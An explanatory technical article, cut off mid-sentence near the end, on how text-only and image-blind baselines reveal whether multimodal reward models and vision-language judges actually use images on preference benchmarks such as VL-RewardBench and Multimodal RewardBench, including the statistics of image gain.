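# Text-only and image-blind baselines for multimodal reward-model benchmarks

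## What is a multimodal reward model, and why test it without the image?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and estimates how good people would find that answer. Developers of large language models rely on reward models because human ratings are slow and costly, and training needs far more of them than people could supply. Developers usually collect a limited number of human comparisons, train the reward model to reproduce them, and then use its scores in place of human ratings. A multimodal reward model rates answers to prompts that include an image or a video. For example, a user might upload a photograph of a road junction and ask which ways a car may turn. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and writes text, drafts several replies, and the reward model rates them. A text-only reward model would get the question and the replies but not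 the photograph.

Developers use a reward model's ratings in training and in selection. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-N selection, the weights stay the same. The model writes N answers to one prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) had a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, write eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, a college-level exam with pictures. When OpenAI's GPT-4o chose among the eight, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. But if a reward model favours replies that merely sound like descriptions of the picture, training with it will produce more replies of that kind.

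### The training loss and pairwise accuracy

The training data consist of preference pairs: a prompt *x* (here an image plus a question), a chosen answer *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected answer *y<sub>l</sub>*. The standard assumption goes back to a 1952 model by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It makes the probability that a person prefers one answer depend only on the difference between the two scores, passed through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which turns any number into a probability. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the human choice. *BaseReward* (2025), a recipe for building multimodal reward models, uses this loss:

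$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

where *r* is the score. If both answers score the same, the probability is 0.5 and the loss about 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2, the loss falls to about 0.13, and if it trails by 2, the loss is about 2.13.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so any part of the score that depends only on the prompt, including the image, cancels out. The image can affect the ranking only through how well it fits a particular answer, for example when a reply mentions three arrows and the photograph shows three. Any part of the score that depends only on the answer remains. So if the chosen answers in a training set tend to be longer or more specific, the network can reduce the loss a lot by learning that pattern without using the image, and the loss does not penalise it for doing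 so.

Pairwise accuracy, the usual test score, is the share of preference pairs in which the model rates the chosen answer above the rejected one, by any margin. Random guessing gives 50%.

Some reward models, called scalar models, output a number directly. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) describes one with 7 billion parameters. Others are vision-language judges, which are general vision-language models prompted to choose the better of two answers. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tested only judges because any general vision-language model can serve as one without further training, and few scalar models were public at the time. Its prompt tells the judge to ignore the length of the answers but also lists "level of detail" among the things to consider, and more detailed answers are usually longer.

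Judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first (or second), a bias that models scoring each answer separately don't have. Benchmark builders therefore shuffle the answers or run each pair in both orders.

### Four benchmarks

A benchmark for reward models is a set of preference pairs with labels that its builders trust. The main benchmarks differ a good deal in who wrote the answers, who decided which answer in each pair was better, and which pairs the builders removed.

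*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the earliest of the four benchmarks. It draws 4,414 image-and-instruction prompts from 14 datasets, covering tasks such as captioning, maths and reading text in pictures, with about 17,000 answers collected from six vision-language models. Six of the authors labelled the answers and were instructed to disregard length. Judges also score single answers and rank several at once, but only the 8,256 pair comparisons matter here. These allow ties, so guessing among the three verdicts does not give 50% accuracy. The only answers the paper reports discarding are refusals and very short ones.

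VL-RewardBench is much smaller and was heavily filtered for difficulty. Its 1,250 pairs comprise 183 general requests, 749 hallucination pairs (mostly about whether an answer describes things not in the picture) and 318 reasoning pairs. For the first two groups, Li and colleagues started from five existing preference datasets. In one, visitors to a public demo voted; in another, GPT-4V supplied the preferences; in a third, the rejected answer is a correct description with errors added. Four small vision-language models then judged every pair three times, and Li and colleagues kept the 3,785 pairs that all four got wrong. Human reviewers reduced those to 932.

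For the reasoning pairs, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions from MMMU-Pro and from MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams. The authors paired answers whose word counts differed by less than about 10%, had GPT-4o draft the labels, and checked them by hand against the official solutions.

This selection does something odd to the scores. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four filter models, gets 28.3%, and its much larger sibling Qwen2-VL-72B gets 39.5%, both well under a coin flip. On randomly sampled pairs with the same mix of tasks, Google's Gemini models exceed 95%. The filter keeps the pairs on which the small models' habits backfire, and larger models evidently share some of those habits. If some of the habits concern wording, then the benchmark still has a pattern in its wording, only reversed. Li and colleagues did check length, and found that the difference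 in word count between chosen and rejected answers centres on zero. That deals with one text shortcut and leaves the rest open. (They also recommend macro accuracy, the mean of the three splits, because hallucination pairs make up 60% of the set. The choice matters: Gemini 1.5 Pro gets 67.2% overall and 62.5% macro.)

Multimodal RewardBench has 5,211 pairs of answers, drawn mostly from six vision-language models and the answer keys of older datasets. Its parts were built in such different ways that a single accuracy figure averages over several kinds of test.

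| Part | Pairs | Where the two answers come from | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 623 | Two models picked at random | Three annotators: one answer right, one wrong |
| General preference | 654 | Two models picked at random | Annotators' preference, where both are right or both wrong |
| Knowledge | 630 | One model, ten attempts | Exam key, plus an expert check of the chosen reasoning |
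| Maths | 514 | One model, ten attempts | Answer key, plus an expert check of the chosen reasoning |
| Coding | 582 | Existing right and wrong code, or original LaTeX against a model's failed attempt | Source dataset, or similarity of the rendered result |
| Bias | 508 | "Unclear" against a guess about the person | Fixed rule |
| Toxicity | 500 | "Yes" against "no" | Source dataset |
| Short visual questions | 1,200 | Correct option against a wrong one | Source dataset |

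For knowledge and maths, Yasunaga and colleagues took both answers from the same model so that style would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The LaTeX pairs lack this control because the chosen answer is always the original source code and the rejected one is always a model's output. The toxicity pairs come from the Hateful Memes dataset, whose licence forbids redistribution, so the public release omits them and has 4,711 pairs.

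The successor, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), covers models that produce images as well as read them. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating an image from text, editing an image, writing sequences that mix text and images, and reasoning about images. The answers come from 23 models and agents. For the first three tasks, nine judges assessed each candidate pair in both orders, and the authors dropped pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three annotators then rated each remaining pair without knowing which models had produced the answers. The authors removed pairs with disputed or lukewarm ratings, which left about half.

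For the reasoning pairs, annotators graded answers one at a time, and the pairs did not go through the nine-judge filter. A chosen answer had to be correct, with all three annotators finding no major error in its reasoning. A rejected answer either had a wrong result or reached the right result by bad reasoning. The best judge in the paper, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 76.3% over the four tasks, and GPT-4o averaged 59.7%.

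### What the wording can give away

One pair in Multimodal RewardBench includes a photograph of traffic lights and a question about how many directions a car waiting there could take once the light turns green. The chosen answer gives three, lists them with their arrows, and adds that a three-way arrow sign hangs between the two red signals. The rejected answer is a single sentence that says two. Someone who couldn't check the answers against the photograph would probably still pick the correct one, because it is longer and names a particular sign in a particular place.

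In other pairs from the same benchmark, the text reveals either almost nothing about the right answer or all of it. One pair asks which US state a picture shows, and the two answers are "C" and "D", so the text is almost no help without the picture. Another asks whether the person in a photograph is wealthy or poor, and the answers are "Unclear" and "Poor". "Unclear" is always right in the bias pairs, since nobody can tell from a face whether someone is wealthy. A program that always picked "Unclear" without seeing the image would therefore score 100% on them, while LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 20.1% with the images.

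If an evaluator can recognise the better answer from its wording, high pairwise accuracy does not show that its verdicts depended on the image. A model that uses the image and a model that favours confident, specific prose can get the same score. The control is an image-blind baseline, which reruns the benchmark with the image missing or wrong.

Direct evidence shows that judges respond to surface features. When Chen and colleagues lengthened answers without changing their meaning, the average score given by GPT-4V rose by 0.6 points and the average given by Gemini rose by 0.75, on a scale of 1 to 5. The surface feature can also be an image. On reasoning pairs where one answer includes an image and the other is text only, Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5 agreed with annotators 88.2% of the time when they preferred the answer with the image, and 38.9% when they preferred the text-only answer.

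Across six judges, accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated above 0.9 with the gain from using the judge for Best-of-8 selection, and Hu and colleagues report correlations above 0.8 for their own benchmark. These correlations are a decent reason to use the scores when choosing a selector, but they don't show what the selector responds to. A stronger general model is likely to be better at both reading pictures and spotting a sloppy argument, and either ability would produce the correlation.

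*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) says that work on these benchmarks still lacks a critical examination of how reliable the judges are. This is slightly unfair to Chen and colleagues, who had already run a tenth of their material without images.

### Blind baselines in visual question answering

Researchers had found the same fault a decade earlier in visual question answering, where a system answers a question about a picture. When Antol and colleagues introduced the VQA dataset in 2015, they also tested a model that received only the question. It scored about 50% on open-ended questions, compared with about 58% for their best model given the image as well.

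Goyal and colleagues showed where much of this came from in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2017). People who write questions about a picture seldom ask about things that aren't in it, so "yes" was the right answer to 87% of the questions that began "Do you see a". "Tennis" was right for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". To fix this, they paired each question with a second, similar image that had a different answer, so that the question alone no longer determined the answer.

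Even when people have checked that a question needs its image, a model may still be able to answer it without one. Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025) built *VMMU* from 2,548 Vietnamese multiple-choice questions taken from school-leaving exams, driving tests and IQ tests. They screened out items whose images contained only text, and three native speakers verified the rest. A later check found that only 7.26% of the questions were answerable from the text. They then removed the diagrams, charts and traffic scenes and gave five proprietary models only the question and the options. Average accuracy fell by 21.27 points to 51.47%, which is still about twice the 25.92% expected by chance. Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.01%.

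Dang and colleagues attribute the remainder to ordinary exam technique, such as eliminating implausible options and applying subject knowledge. They argue against contamination, meaning that the questions were in the models' training data. When they classified two models' blind responses, elimination and subject knowledge accounted for 63% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 78% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini's responses described 253 questions as remembered, but the researchers could match only 56 of those to the original exam. This check is weaker than it looks because it detects only memorisation that appears in a model's response. Elimination still seems the more likely explanation for most of the gap.

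With the images restored, on average 42% of the models' remaining errors were the same wrong option that the model had picked without the image. Some of those questions may lead models to one particular mistake with or without the diagram, but the figure is what one would expect if the image often failed to change an answer that the text had already suggested.

An evaluator on a preference benchmark has more text to work with than these models had. It gets the question and two complete answers, usually written by a model that was given the image.

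## How is an image-blind baseline built, and what does each kind measure?

People use image-blind baselines to test whether an evaluator could do well on a benchmark from its text alone, and whether a particular model uses the images it receives. A model may use the images even when the text alone is enough. For example, if the longer answer were the better one in every pair, a program that counts words would score 100%, but that would not be evidence that a model with the same score had counted words.

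This problem first came up in natural language inference, where a system gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis. Models trained on the hypothesis alone do well above chance, but that doesn't establish that models given both sentences ignore the premise. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested whether they do by editing premises to produce examples that the hypothesis-only models get wrong. Models with the full input got most of them right. A strong partial-input baseline therefore shows that models could be ignoring the rest of the input, but finding out whether a particular model does so requires an experiment on that model.

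### The best possible blind accuracy

Let *t* be the text of a preference pair: the question and the two answers in the order shown. Let *p*(*t*) be the probability that the first answer is the preferred one, given that text and nothing else. A blind evaluator has no way to vary its verdict with the image. If it picks the first answer it is right with probability *p*, and if it picks the second it is right with probability 1 − *p*, so the best it can do is the larger of the two. Averaged over texts, the best possible blind accuracy is

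$$A^{*}_{\text{blind}} = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\max\big(p(t),\, 1-p(t)\big)\big]$$

Rough guesses at *p* for three pairs described earlier are 0.5 for the question about the US state (answers "C" and "D"), 1 for "Unclear" against "Poor", and 0.9 for the traffic lights. With these values, a benchmark made of equal numbers of these three kinds of pair would have a best possible blind accuracy of 80%.

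Nobody knows *p*(*t*) for a real benchmark. But any actual blind evaluator picks one answer for each text, so on that text it is right with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, which is at most the larger of the two. Sampling luck aside, its score cannot exceed the best possible blind score. A blind score of 65% therefore shows that the text alone is enough to reach at least 65% accuracy, but a score of 50% shows very little, since a better evaluator might have found a pattern that this one missed. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives an example from a standard inference dataset, where researchers had labelled as "hard" the examples that hypothesis-only models got wrong. A model given the hypothesis plus one word of the premise solved 15% of them.

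The formula describes the process that produces the pairs, whereas a baseline is scored on a finite benchmark. A list of the 1,250 correct labels in VL-RewardBench would score 100% without any images, but we would learn nothing about the benchmark's wording from that score. A blind baseline must therefore be scored on pairs whose labels it hasn't been given.

### Evaluators that receive only text

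The common designs differ in what the evaluator gets to work with:

| Baseline | What the evaluator receives | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Length or style rule | A surface feature of the two answers | That one feature predicts the labels |
| Off-the-shelf text-only reward model | Question and answers | General preferences about text predict the labels |
| Text-only model trained on similar pairs | Question and answers | Patterns peculiar to this kind of data predict the labels |
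| Multimodal model, image removed | Question and answers | This model can reach its verdicts without an image |
| Blank-image control | Question, answers, empty image | The same, with the usual input format |
| Shuffled-image control | Question, answers, another item's image | This model's accuracy survives wrong visual content |
| Text-only model with a caption | Question, answers, a description of the image | The description carries enough of the image |

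The simplest baseline is a length rule, such as always picking the longer answer. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) counted how often the chosen answer was the longer one in three multimodal preference datasets, which is also the accuracy this rule would get. The figures were 67.8% for RLHF-V, 59.8% for VLFeedback and 31.5% for POVID. Picking the shorter answer would score up to 68.5% on POVID. They then cut each test set down until chosen and rejected answers were equally long. Text-only reward models lost only a little accuracy, so length was just one of several patterns they relied on.

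Some style rules need a model to apply them. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* gave GPT-4o the question and both answers, but not the image. GPT-4o was told to pick the more informative answer, whether or not it was true. People doing the same task on 100 pairs from each of two benchmarks agreed with GPT-4o 91% and 94% of the time. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, after the researchers corrected labelling errors by hand, a rule that always chose the more informative answer would pick the preferred one in about 68% of pairs. GPT-4o scored 66.5% on the same data when it was given the image and asked to pick the better answer.

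An off-the-shelf text-only reward model tests the broader question of whether ordinary preferences about text carry over to questions about pictures. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used one called Tulu-2.5-RM. Such a model hasn't been trained on multimodal preference pairs, so a high score can't come from the habits of the people who built those datasets. A low score can also reflect a pattern in the wording. Tulu-2.5-RM got 38.9% on VL-RewardBench, so reversing each of its verdicts would give about 61%. This is consistent with the reversed pattern that the benchmark's filtering could leave in its wording, and the maximum in the formula counts a pattern in either direction.

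The most demanding design trains a text-only model on the benchmark's own kind of data. For reward models, the natural version is a text-only twin. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, the twin starts from the same weights as the multimodal model and trains on the same pairs with the same loss. It scores an answer *a* to a question *q* without the image *v*, using *r*<sub>t</sub>(*q*, *a*) instead of *r*(*v*, *q*, *a*), so it can learn only from the text.

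Training a model without the images can reveal that much of a benchmark is answerable from text alone. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test, the model beat every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average.

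Most benchmarks have only a test set, so Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, use cross-validation. They split the test questions into five parts, train a text-only model (Qwen2-7B) on four of them, score it on the fifth, and rotate until every question has a score from a model that never trained on it. On VSI-Bench, whose questions about videos of rooms come largely from templates, the score rose from 24.7 before training to 42.7 after, partly because more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2".

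An untrained baseline can completely miss patterns that a trained one exploits. Training Qwen2-7B without images added 5.4 points on MMStar, which was screened for questions that need the image, and 13.6 on VSI-Bench, although the untrained model had scored about the same on both (24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions). On the college-level exam MMMU, training added nothing on Brown and colleagues' main measure, but GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images, presumably from its knowledge of the subjects. A small trained model and a large untrained one measure different things, and the best possible blind accuracy is at least as high as the better of their scores.

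When questions share a scene, splitting them randomly lets a trained baseline learn about a scene in one part and exploit it in another. Keeping each scene within one part lowered the score of a simpler diagnostic, a random forest, from 43.0 to 38.8. Pairs in a preference benchmark often share an image, so those pairs also need to be kept in the same part. The trained baseline also gets correct labels that a judge under test never had, so its success doesn't show that the judge exploits the same patterns. Such exploitation is a more immediate concern for trained reward models, because developers do train them on data of the same kind. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions from VSI-Bench's templates, with the videos, its score rose by 20.4 points when tested with video and by 18.8 when tested without it.

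### The same model with its image missing or wrong

An experimenter can test whether a given multimodal model uses its images by keeping the model the same and changing the image. None of the designs described so far can show this.

The simplest way to build an image-blind baseline is to delete the image. This changes the input format, and some models were never trained on prompts without an image. Substituting a blank image keeps the usual format while removing the content. Shuffling the images gives each item a real photograph that belongs to another item. *Perceptual Score* (2021) formalised this control as a model's ordinary accuracy minus its average accuracy over several random reassignments of the images.

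All three controls leave the model blind in the sense the formula requires. A blank or randomly drawn image carries no information about which answer people preferred for this question, so the model's expected accuracy still can't exceed the best possible blind accuracy. The three controls can nevertheless give quite different scores. Suppose a judge gets 70% with the right image, 65% with none and 55% with a wrong one. Replacing the right image with a wrong one lowers accuracy by 15 points, and 10 of those points are harm done by the wrong image, because accuracy is 10 points higher with no image at all. *SHAPE* (2022) explains that shuffling creates a new dataset in which text and image are unrelated, so the score depends partly on how closely the two matched in the original dataset, as well as on the model.

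The choice of wrong image affects how hard the test is. If the question is how many flags line a street, a judge may dismiss a photograph of a kitchen as irrelevant. A photograph of another street with a different number of flags is harder. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports on models trained to withhold an answer when the image doesn't fit the question. The training eliminated made-up answers to blank images, and the remaining failures were on wrong images of the kind the question asks about. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) found that judges also differ in whether they change more verdicts when given a blank image or a wrong one.

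Images can also be blanked during training. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) trained two copies of a model on the same 2,880 prompts, one with the real images and the other with a grey canvas in place of every image. It then tested both copies with real images. Comparing the two copies measures what the model learned from the training images. Blanking the image at test time measures how much the trained model relies on that image, and a model could learn little from its training images and still rely heavily on the test image.

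### Captions

A caption baseline gives a text-only evaluator a written description in place of the image. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4V write detailed descriptions and gave them to judges, including text-only models such as LLaMA-2-70b. In Cascade, the version by Li, Lin and colleagues, Llama-3.2-Vision writes a question-specific description of the image, and Tulu-2.5-RM then scores the answers with that description added to the text.

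Strictly speaking this isn't a blind baseline, because information from the image reaches the evaluator through the words. The useful comparison is with the same text-only evaluator without the caption. The difference shows how much the description helped, and it understates what the image could have contributed, since descriptions leave things out. In one example from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, the question asks for the name of a park and one answer claims that the name is inscribed on a bench. The caption doesn't mention whether any name is visible, so the judge accepts the invented one. (The caption method tested there also leaves the image in the prompt, so it belongs with the sighted evaluators.)

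Letting the captioner read the candidate answers first is also a problem, because it can then do most of the judging by mentioning exactly the detail on which they differ.

### Image gain and its cap

Image gain is a model's accuracy with the image minus the same model's accuracy without it. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), the MMStar paper, used this difference for question answering and called it multi-modal gain. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* later introduced it for judges as the Image Reliance Score.

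The gain can never exceed the share of pairs on which the sighted and blind verdicts disagree. Where the two verdicts agree, they are both right or both wrong, and the pair adds nothing to the difference in accuracy. Where they disagree, the pair adds at most one. Khanbayov and Kurban prove this for any fixed substitute image. In symbols, let *b* be the number of pairs that the model gets right only with the image, *c* the number it gets right only without, and *n* the total. With two possible verdicts and no ties, the gain *G* and the disagreement rate *D* are

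$$G = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad D = \frac{b+c}{n}, \qquad G = D - \frac{2c}{n} \le D$$

A large accuracy gain from adding the image requires many changed verdicts, but a small gain can occur whether few or many verdicts change. For example, two judges might each get 700 of 1,000 pairs right with the image and 650 right without it.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the image | 640 | 500 |
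| Right only with the image | 60 | 200 |
| Right only without the image | 10 | 150 |
| Wrong both times | 290 | 150 |
| Image gain | 5 points | 5 points |
| Verdicts that change | 7% | 35% |
| 95% interval for the gain, paired | 3.4 to 6.6 points | 1.3 to 8.7 points |

The intervals come from treating each pair as its own small experiment. A pair counts +1 if the image turned a wrong verdict into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers is *G*, the average of their squares is *D*, and so the standard error of the gain is

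$$\mathrm{SE}(G) = \sqrt{\frac{D - G^{2}}{n}}$$

The paired standard error is 0.82 points in case A and 1.86 in case B, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions gives a standard error of 2.09 points in both cases, and an interval from 0.9 to 9.1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired version because it requires nothing extra. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) attributes the smaller standard error to the covariance between the two sets of scores, which is large in case A and small in case B.

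Pairs that share an image are not independent, which widens the interval. Suppose the 1,000 pairs come from 250 images with four pairs each, and the +1s and −1s for the same image have a correlation of 0.3. The standard error then grows by a factor of √(1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 1.38. The interval becomes 2.8 to 7.2 points in case A and just under zero to 10 points in case B. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that this kind of correction, which uses a single correlation for every group, matches the more general clustered formula when the groups are alike. The general formula is safer when some images produce near-duplicate pairs and others don't.

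In case A, the image rarely changes the verdict, and when it does, it usually helps. Case B is ambiguous because two explanations would produce the same table. The judge may use the image often and misread it nearly as often as it reads it correctly, or the image may settle 50 pairs while another 300 verdicts change at random, half of them for the better. Running the judge twice with the same image would distinguish these explanations, because random changes would also appear between those runs. Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that they didn't run any condition twice, and few evaluations do. *Judge Anything* (2025) ran each comparison three times and took the majority verdict, which reduces this noise.

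The benchmark also limits how much a model can gain from images. The multimodal reward model that Li, Wen and colleagues trained on POVID scored 98.8% on the POVID test set without images and 100% with them. That 1.2-point gain was the largest possible, so it provides almost no evidence of how well the model would use an image when it needed one.

Asadi and colleagues prefer a ratio they call the mirage score, which is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, but it doesn't correct for guessing. On preference pairs, a judge that gets 60% with the image and 50% without has a ratio of 83%, although all its accuracy above chance comes from the image. The ratio is less misleading on questions with four or five options, but for preference pairs the difference between the two accuracies is the better measure. Reporting the four counts in the table is best, because readers can calculate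 either measure from them.

### What can go wrong

Counting ties as errors can exaggerate how much images help. A judge that may declare a tie has good reason to do so more often when it can't check the answers against the image, and counting those ties as errors lowers its blind accuracy. Khanbayov and Kurban calculate the effect for a blind evaluator that can't tell two answers apart from their text. If it gives them equal scores in a fraction *p*<sub>tie</sub> of cases and otherwise guesses, its accuracy is (1 − *p*<sub>tie</sub>)/2. With ties in 40% of cases, that is 30%, although the evaluator is no worse at telling the answers apart than one that guesses every time and gets 50%. Counting each tie as half a correct answer brings it back to 50%. The scoring rule also has a large effect when the images are present. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4V agreed with people on 63.6%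 of pairs when ties counted and on 77.3% when they didn't.

The chance score also depends on how the benchmark handles answer order. If it runs each pair in both orders and averages the results, a judge that always picks the first answer gets 50%. If it gives credit only when the judge is right in both orders, that judge gets 0%, and one that tosses a coin each time gets 25%. Either rule is defensible, but the experimenter has to use the same one with and without the image.

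Some models decline to answer without the image. When Chen and colleagues gave their judges 425 pairs without images, GPT-4V returned verdicts on 355 and Gemini on 385. With a caption in place of the image, GPT-4V returned verdicts on all 425. If a judge answered 355 of the 425 pairs and was right on 65% of those, its blind accuracy would be 65% with the missing verdicts left out and 54% with them counted as errors. That 11-point difference is more than twice the image gain in the worked example. It is better to compare accuracy with and without the image only on pairs that have a verdict in both conditions, though those pairs may be the easy ones, and better still to require the judge to choose a response for every pair.

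A low blind score on multiple-choice questions may result mostly from refusals and badly formatted answers. Without images, GPT-4 Turbo scored 10.1% on the SEED benchmark, where guessing gets 24.3%. Its score rose to 26.8% when the MMStar researchers added two worked examples to the prompt to reduce refusals and fix the format.

The wording of the prompt also affects an image-blind score. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from questions in three benchmarks and tested GPT-5.1 with two prompts, one that didn't mention the removal and one that said the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 subjects and higher in 5. Models that aren't told the image is missing often describe one anyway and reason from that description, but it isn't clear why this should produce better answers. The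 higher of the two scores should be used as the lower bound on how well the questions can be answered from text alone. To measure what one model gains from its images, the prompt should be the same with and without them.

Accuracy can also fall because the input is unlike anything in the model's training. A reward model that has always received an image may produce largely arbitrary scores without one, and its image gain will then include the drop caused by the unfamiliar input. The models in *Same Reward, Different Skills* reacted this way, giving default responses that weren't among the permitted answers. Substituting a blank image or an unrelated photograph doesn't remove the problem, because those inputs are unusual too. A text-only twin avoids it because it was trained without images, but the twin is a different model, so its results only provide information about the benchmark.

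Contamination, by contrast, can shrink the image gain, because a model that saw the benchmark's pairs and labels in training may give the right verdict with or without the image. A model that had memorised the labels would then look the same as one that relied on wording. VL-RewardBench is at risk because many of its pairs come from public preference datasets that developers also use for training. The MMStar paper suggests checking for contamination by comparing a vision-language model, tested without images, with the language model it was built on. Sphinx-X-MoE got 43.6% on MMMU without images, 17.9 points more than its language model, Mixtral-8x7B, and the paper takes the excess as a sign that questions had leaked into the multimodal training. But the paper also reports that Mixtral got 35.1% when given two worked examples, which closes about half the gap, so much of the apparent leak may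 be a difference in following the answer format. Asadi and colleagues guarded against contamination more cleanly by building their X-ray model from a language model released a year before the benchmark existed.

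## How well do text-only reward models score on multimodal benchmarks?

Text-only reward models score below chance overall on VL-RewardBench, which seems to be the only major benchmark with published scores for them. Li, Lin and colleagues tested two models, both built on Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. Tulu-2.5-RM, trained on several public text-preference datasets, picked the preferred answer in 43.2% of the general pairs, 31.4% of the hallucination pairs and 54.1% of the reasoning pairs, or 38.9% overall. Tulu-3-RM, trained on newer preference data, scored 45.4%, 36.6% and 56.6%, or 43.0% overall.

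It would be easy to conclude that the wording in VL-RewardBench gives nothing away. The hallucination score is strong evidence that it does.

### What a score below 50% means

If the wording carried no information about the labels, any text-only evaluator would score about 50%. With 749 hallucination pairs, the standard error at 50% is 1.8 points. Tulu-2.5-RM scores 18.6 points below 50%, or about ten standard errors. So the wording and the labels are related, and Tulu-2.5-RM tends to give higher scores to the answers that people rejected. Its general and reasoning scores are both within two standard errors of 50%, so they are little evidence for or against such a relationship in those categories.

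Reversing all of Tulu-2.5-RM's verdicts would give 61.1% overall, assuming it never gives two answers the same score. (If ties count as errors, they remain errors after the reversal.) But this isn't a fair baseline, because the decision to reverse depends on the labels. Anyone allowed to reverse an evaluator after seeing its score can always report at least 50%, even if the evaluator is guessing.

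Tulu-2.5-RM scores 38.9% as released and 61.1% with its verdicts reversed. Choosing the better direction after seeing the results would raise a random guesser's score by only about one point on 1,250 pairs, so it doesn't explain the 61.1%. The gain is larger on small subsets (about three points on the 183 general pairs), and it grows with the number of choices. For example, reversing only the general and hallucination verdicts would give 63.2%. A fair test would choose the direction on some of the pairs and score the model on the rest. The hallucination result would almost certainly hold, but the reversed model would then be a baseline with a little training on the benchmark.

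The below-chance score also shows that 50% is not always the right baseline for judges that see the image. A judge with text preferences like Tulu-2.5-RM's would score about 31% on the hallucination pairs if it ignored the image, so a score of 50% would suggest that the image was helping. A judge with the opposite preferences could score almost 70% without the image.

### Did the benchmark's filtering cause this?

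Li, Wei and colleagues kept a general or hallucination pair only if four small vision-language models all got it wrong, but they didn't filter the reasoning pairs this way. If the filter created the reversed signal, text-only models should score below 50% on the general and hallucination pairs but not on the reasoning pairs. Both Tulu models show this pattern, as do ten of the eleven open vision-language models in the benchmark's own results. The eleventh differs only in that it didn't score below 50% on the hallucination pairs.

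A filter like this can easily reverse a pattern. Suppose the more detailed answer is better in 600 of 1,000 pairs. Suppose also that the small models tend to prefer detailed answers, so all four are wrong on 5% of the pairs where the detailed answer is better and on 30% of the pairs where it is worse. The filter then keeps 30 pairs where the detailed answer is better and 120 where it is worse. Always picking the more detailed answer would score 60% on the original pairs and 20% on the filtered ones.

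But the filter probably isn't the whole explanation, because the hallucination datasets may have had a reversed pattern before filtering. Of the 895 pairs the reviewers tagged by type of error, 531 had errors about whether an object was in the picture. An invented object usually makes an answer more detailed. In one pair, about what is still on a tray, the accurate answer mentions two portions of fries, and the inaccurate one mentions two hot dogs and some fries. Tulu-2.5-RM gave the accurate answer 0.57 and the inaccurate one 1.21. In another pair, Tulu-3-RM gave a higher score to an answer that counted exactly 47 bananas than to one that said there were at least 26. Li, Lin and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the text-only models' mistakes, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is.

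The general pairs come from other datasets but went through the same filter. Text-only models do better on them than on the hallucination pairs, which suggests that the filter isn't the main reason for their low scores there.

Text-only reward models can also do worse than chance on questions not filtered for difficulty. TextVQA consists of questions about writing in photographs. Li, Lin and colleagues had Llama-3.2-Vision, an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model, write eight answers to each question and reward models choose among them. Random choice was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 42.6% for Tulu-2.5-RM and 27.4% for Tulu-3-RM. One possible reason is that the prompt asked for a single word or phrase, while models trained on chat replies favour wordier answers that don't match the answer key.

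Scoring a text-only model on randomly sampled pairs from VL-RewardBench's source datasets would show how much the filter contributed. Li, Wei and colleagues built such a sample, but they report results on it only for evaluators that receive the images. The most likely explanation is that the filter strengthened a pattern already in the hallucination datasets.

### Merging a text-only reward model with a vision-language model

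Li, Lin and colleagues ran the text-only models as baselines for a method that lets a text-only reward model take images as input without further training. Llama-3.2-Vision consists of an image encoder, a language model, and an adapter that feeds the encoder's output into the language model. That language model and the reward model Tulu-2.5-RM both descend from Llama-3.1-8B, so their layers have the same shape and their weights can be combined number by number. The merged model keeps the image encoder and adapter from Llama-3.2-Vision and the final scoring layer from the reward model, and the layers in between combine weights from both.

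The simplest combination is a weighted average. A more successful one, task arithmetic, works with the changes that each model made to the weights of their common ancestor:

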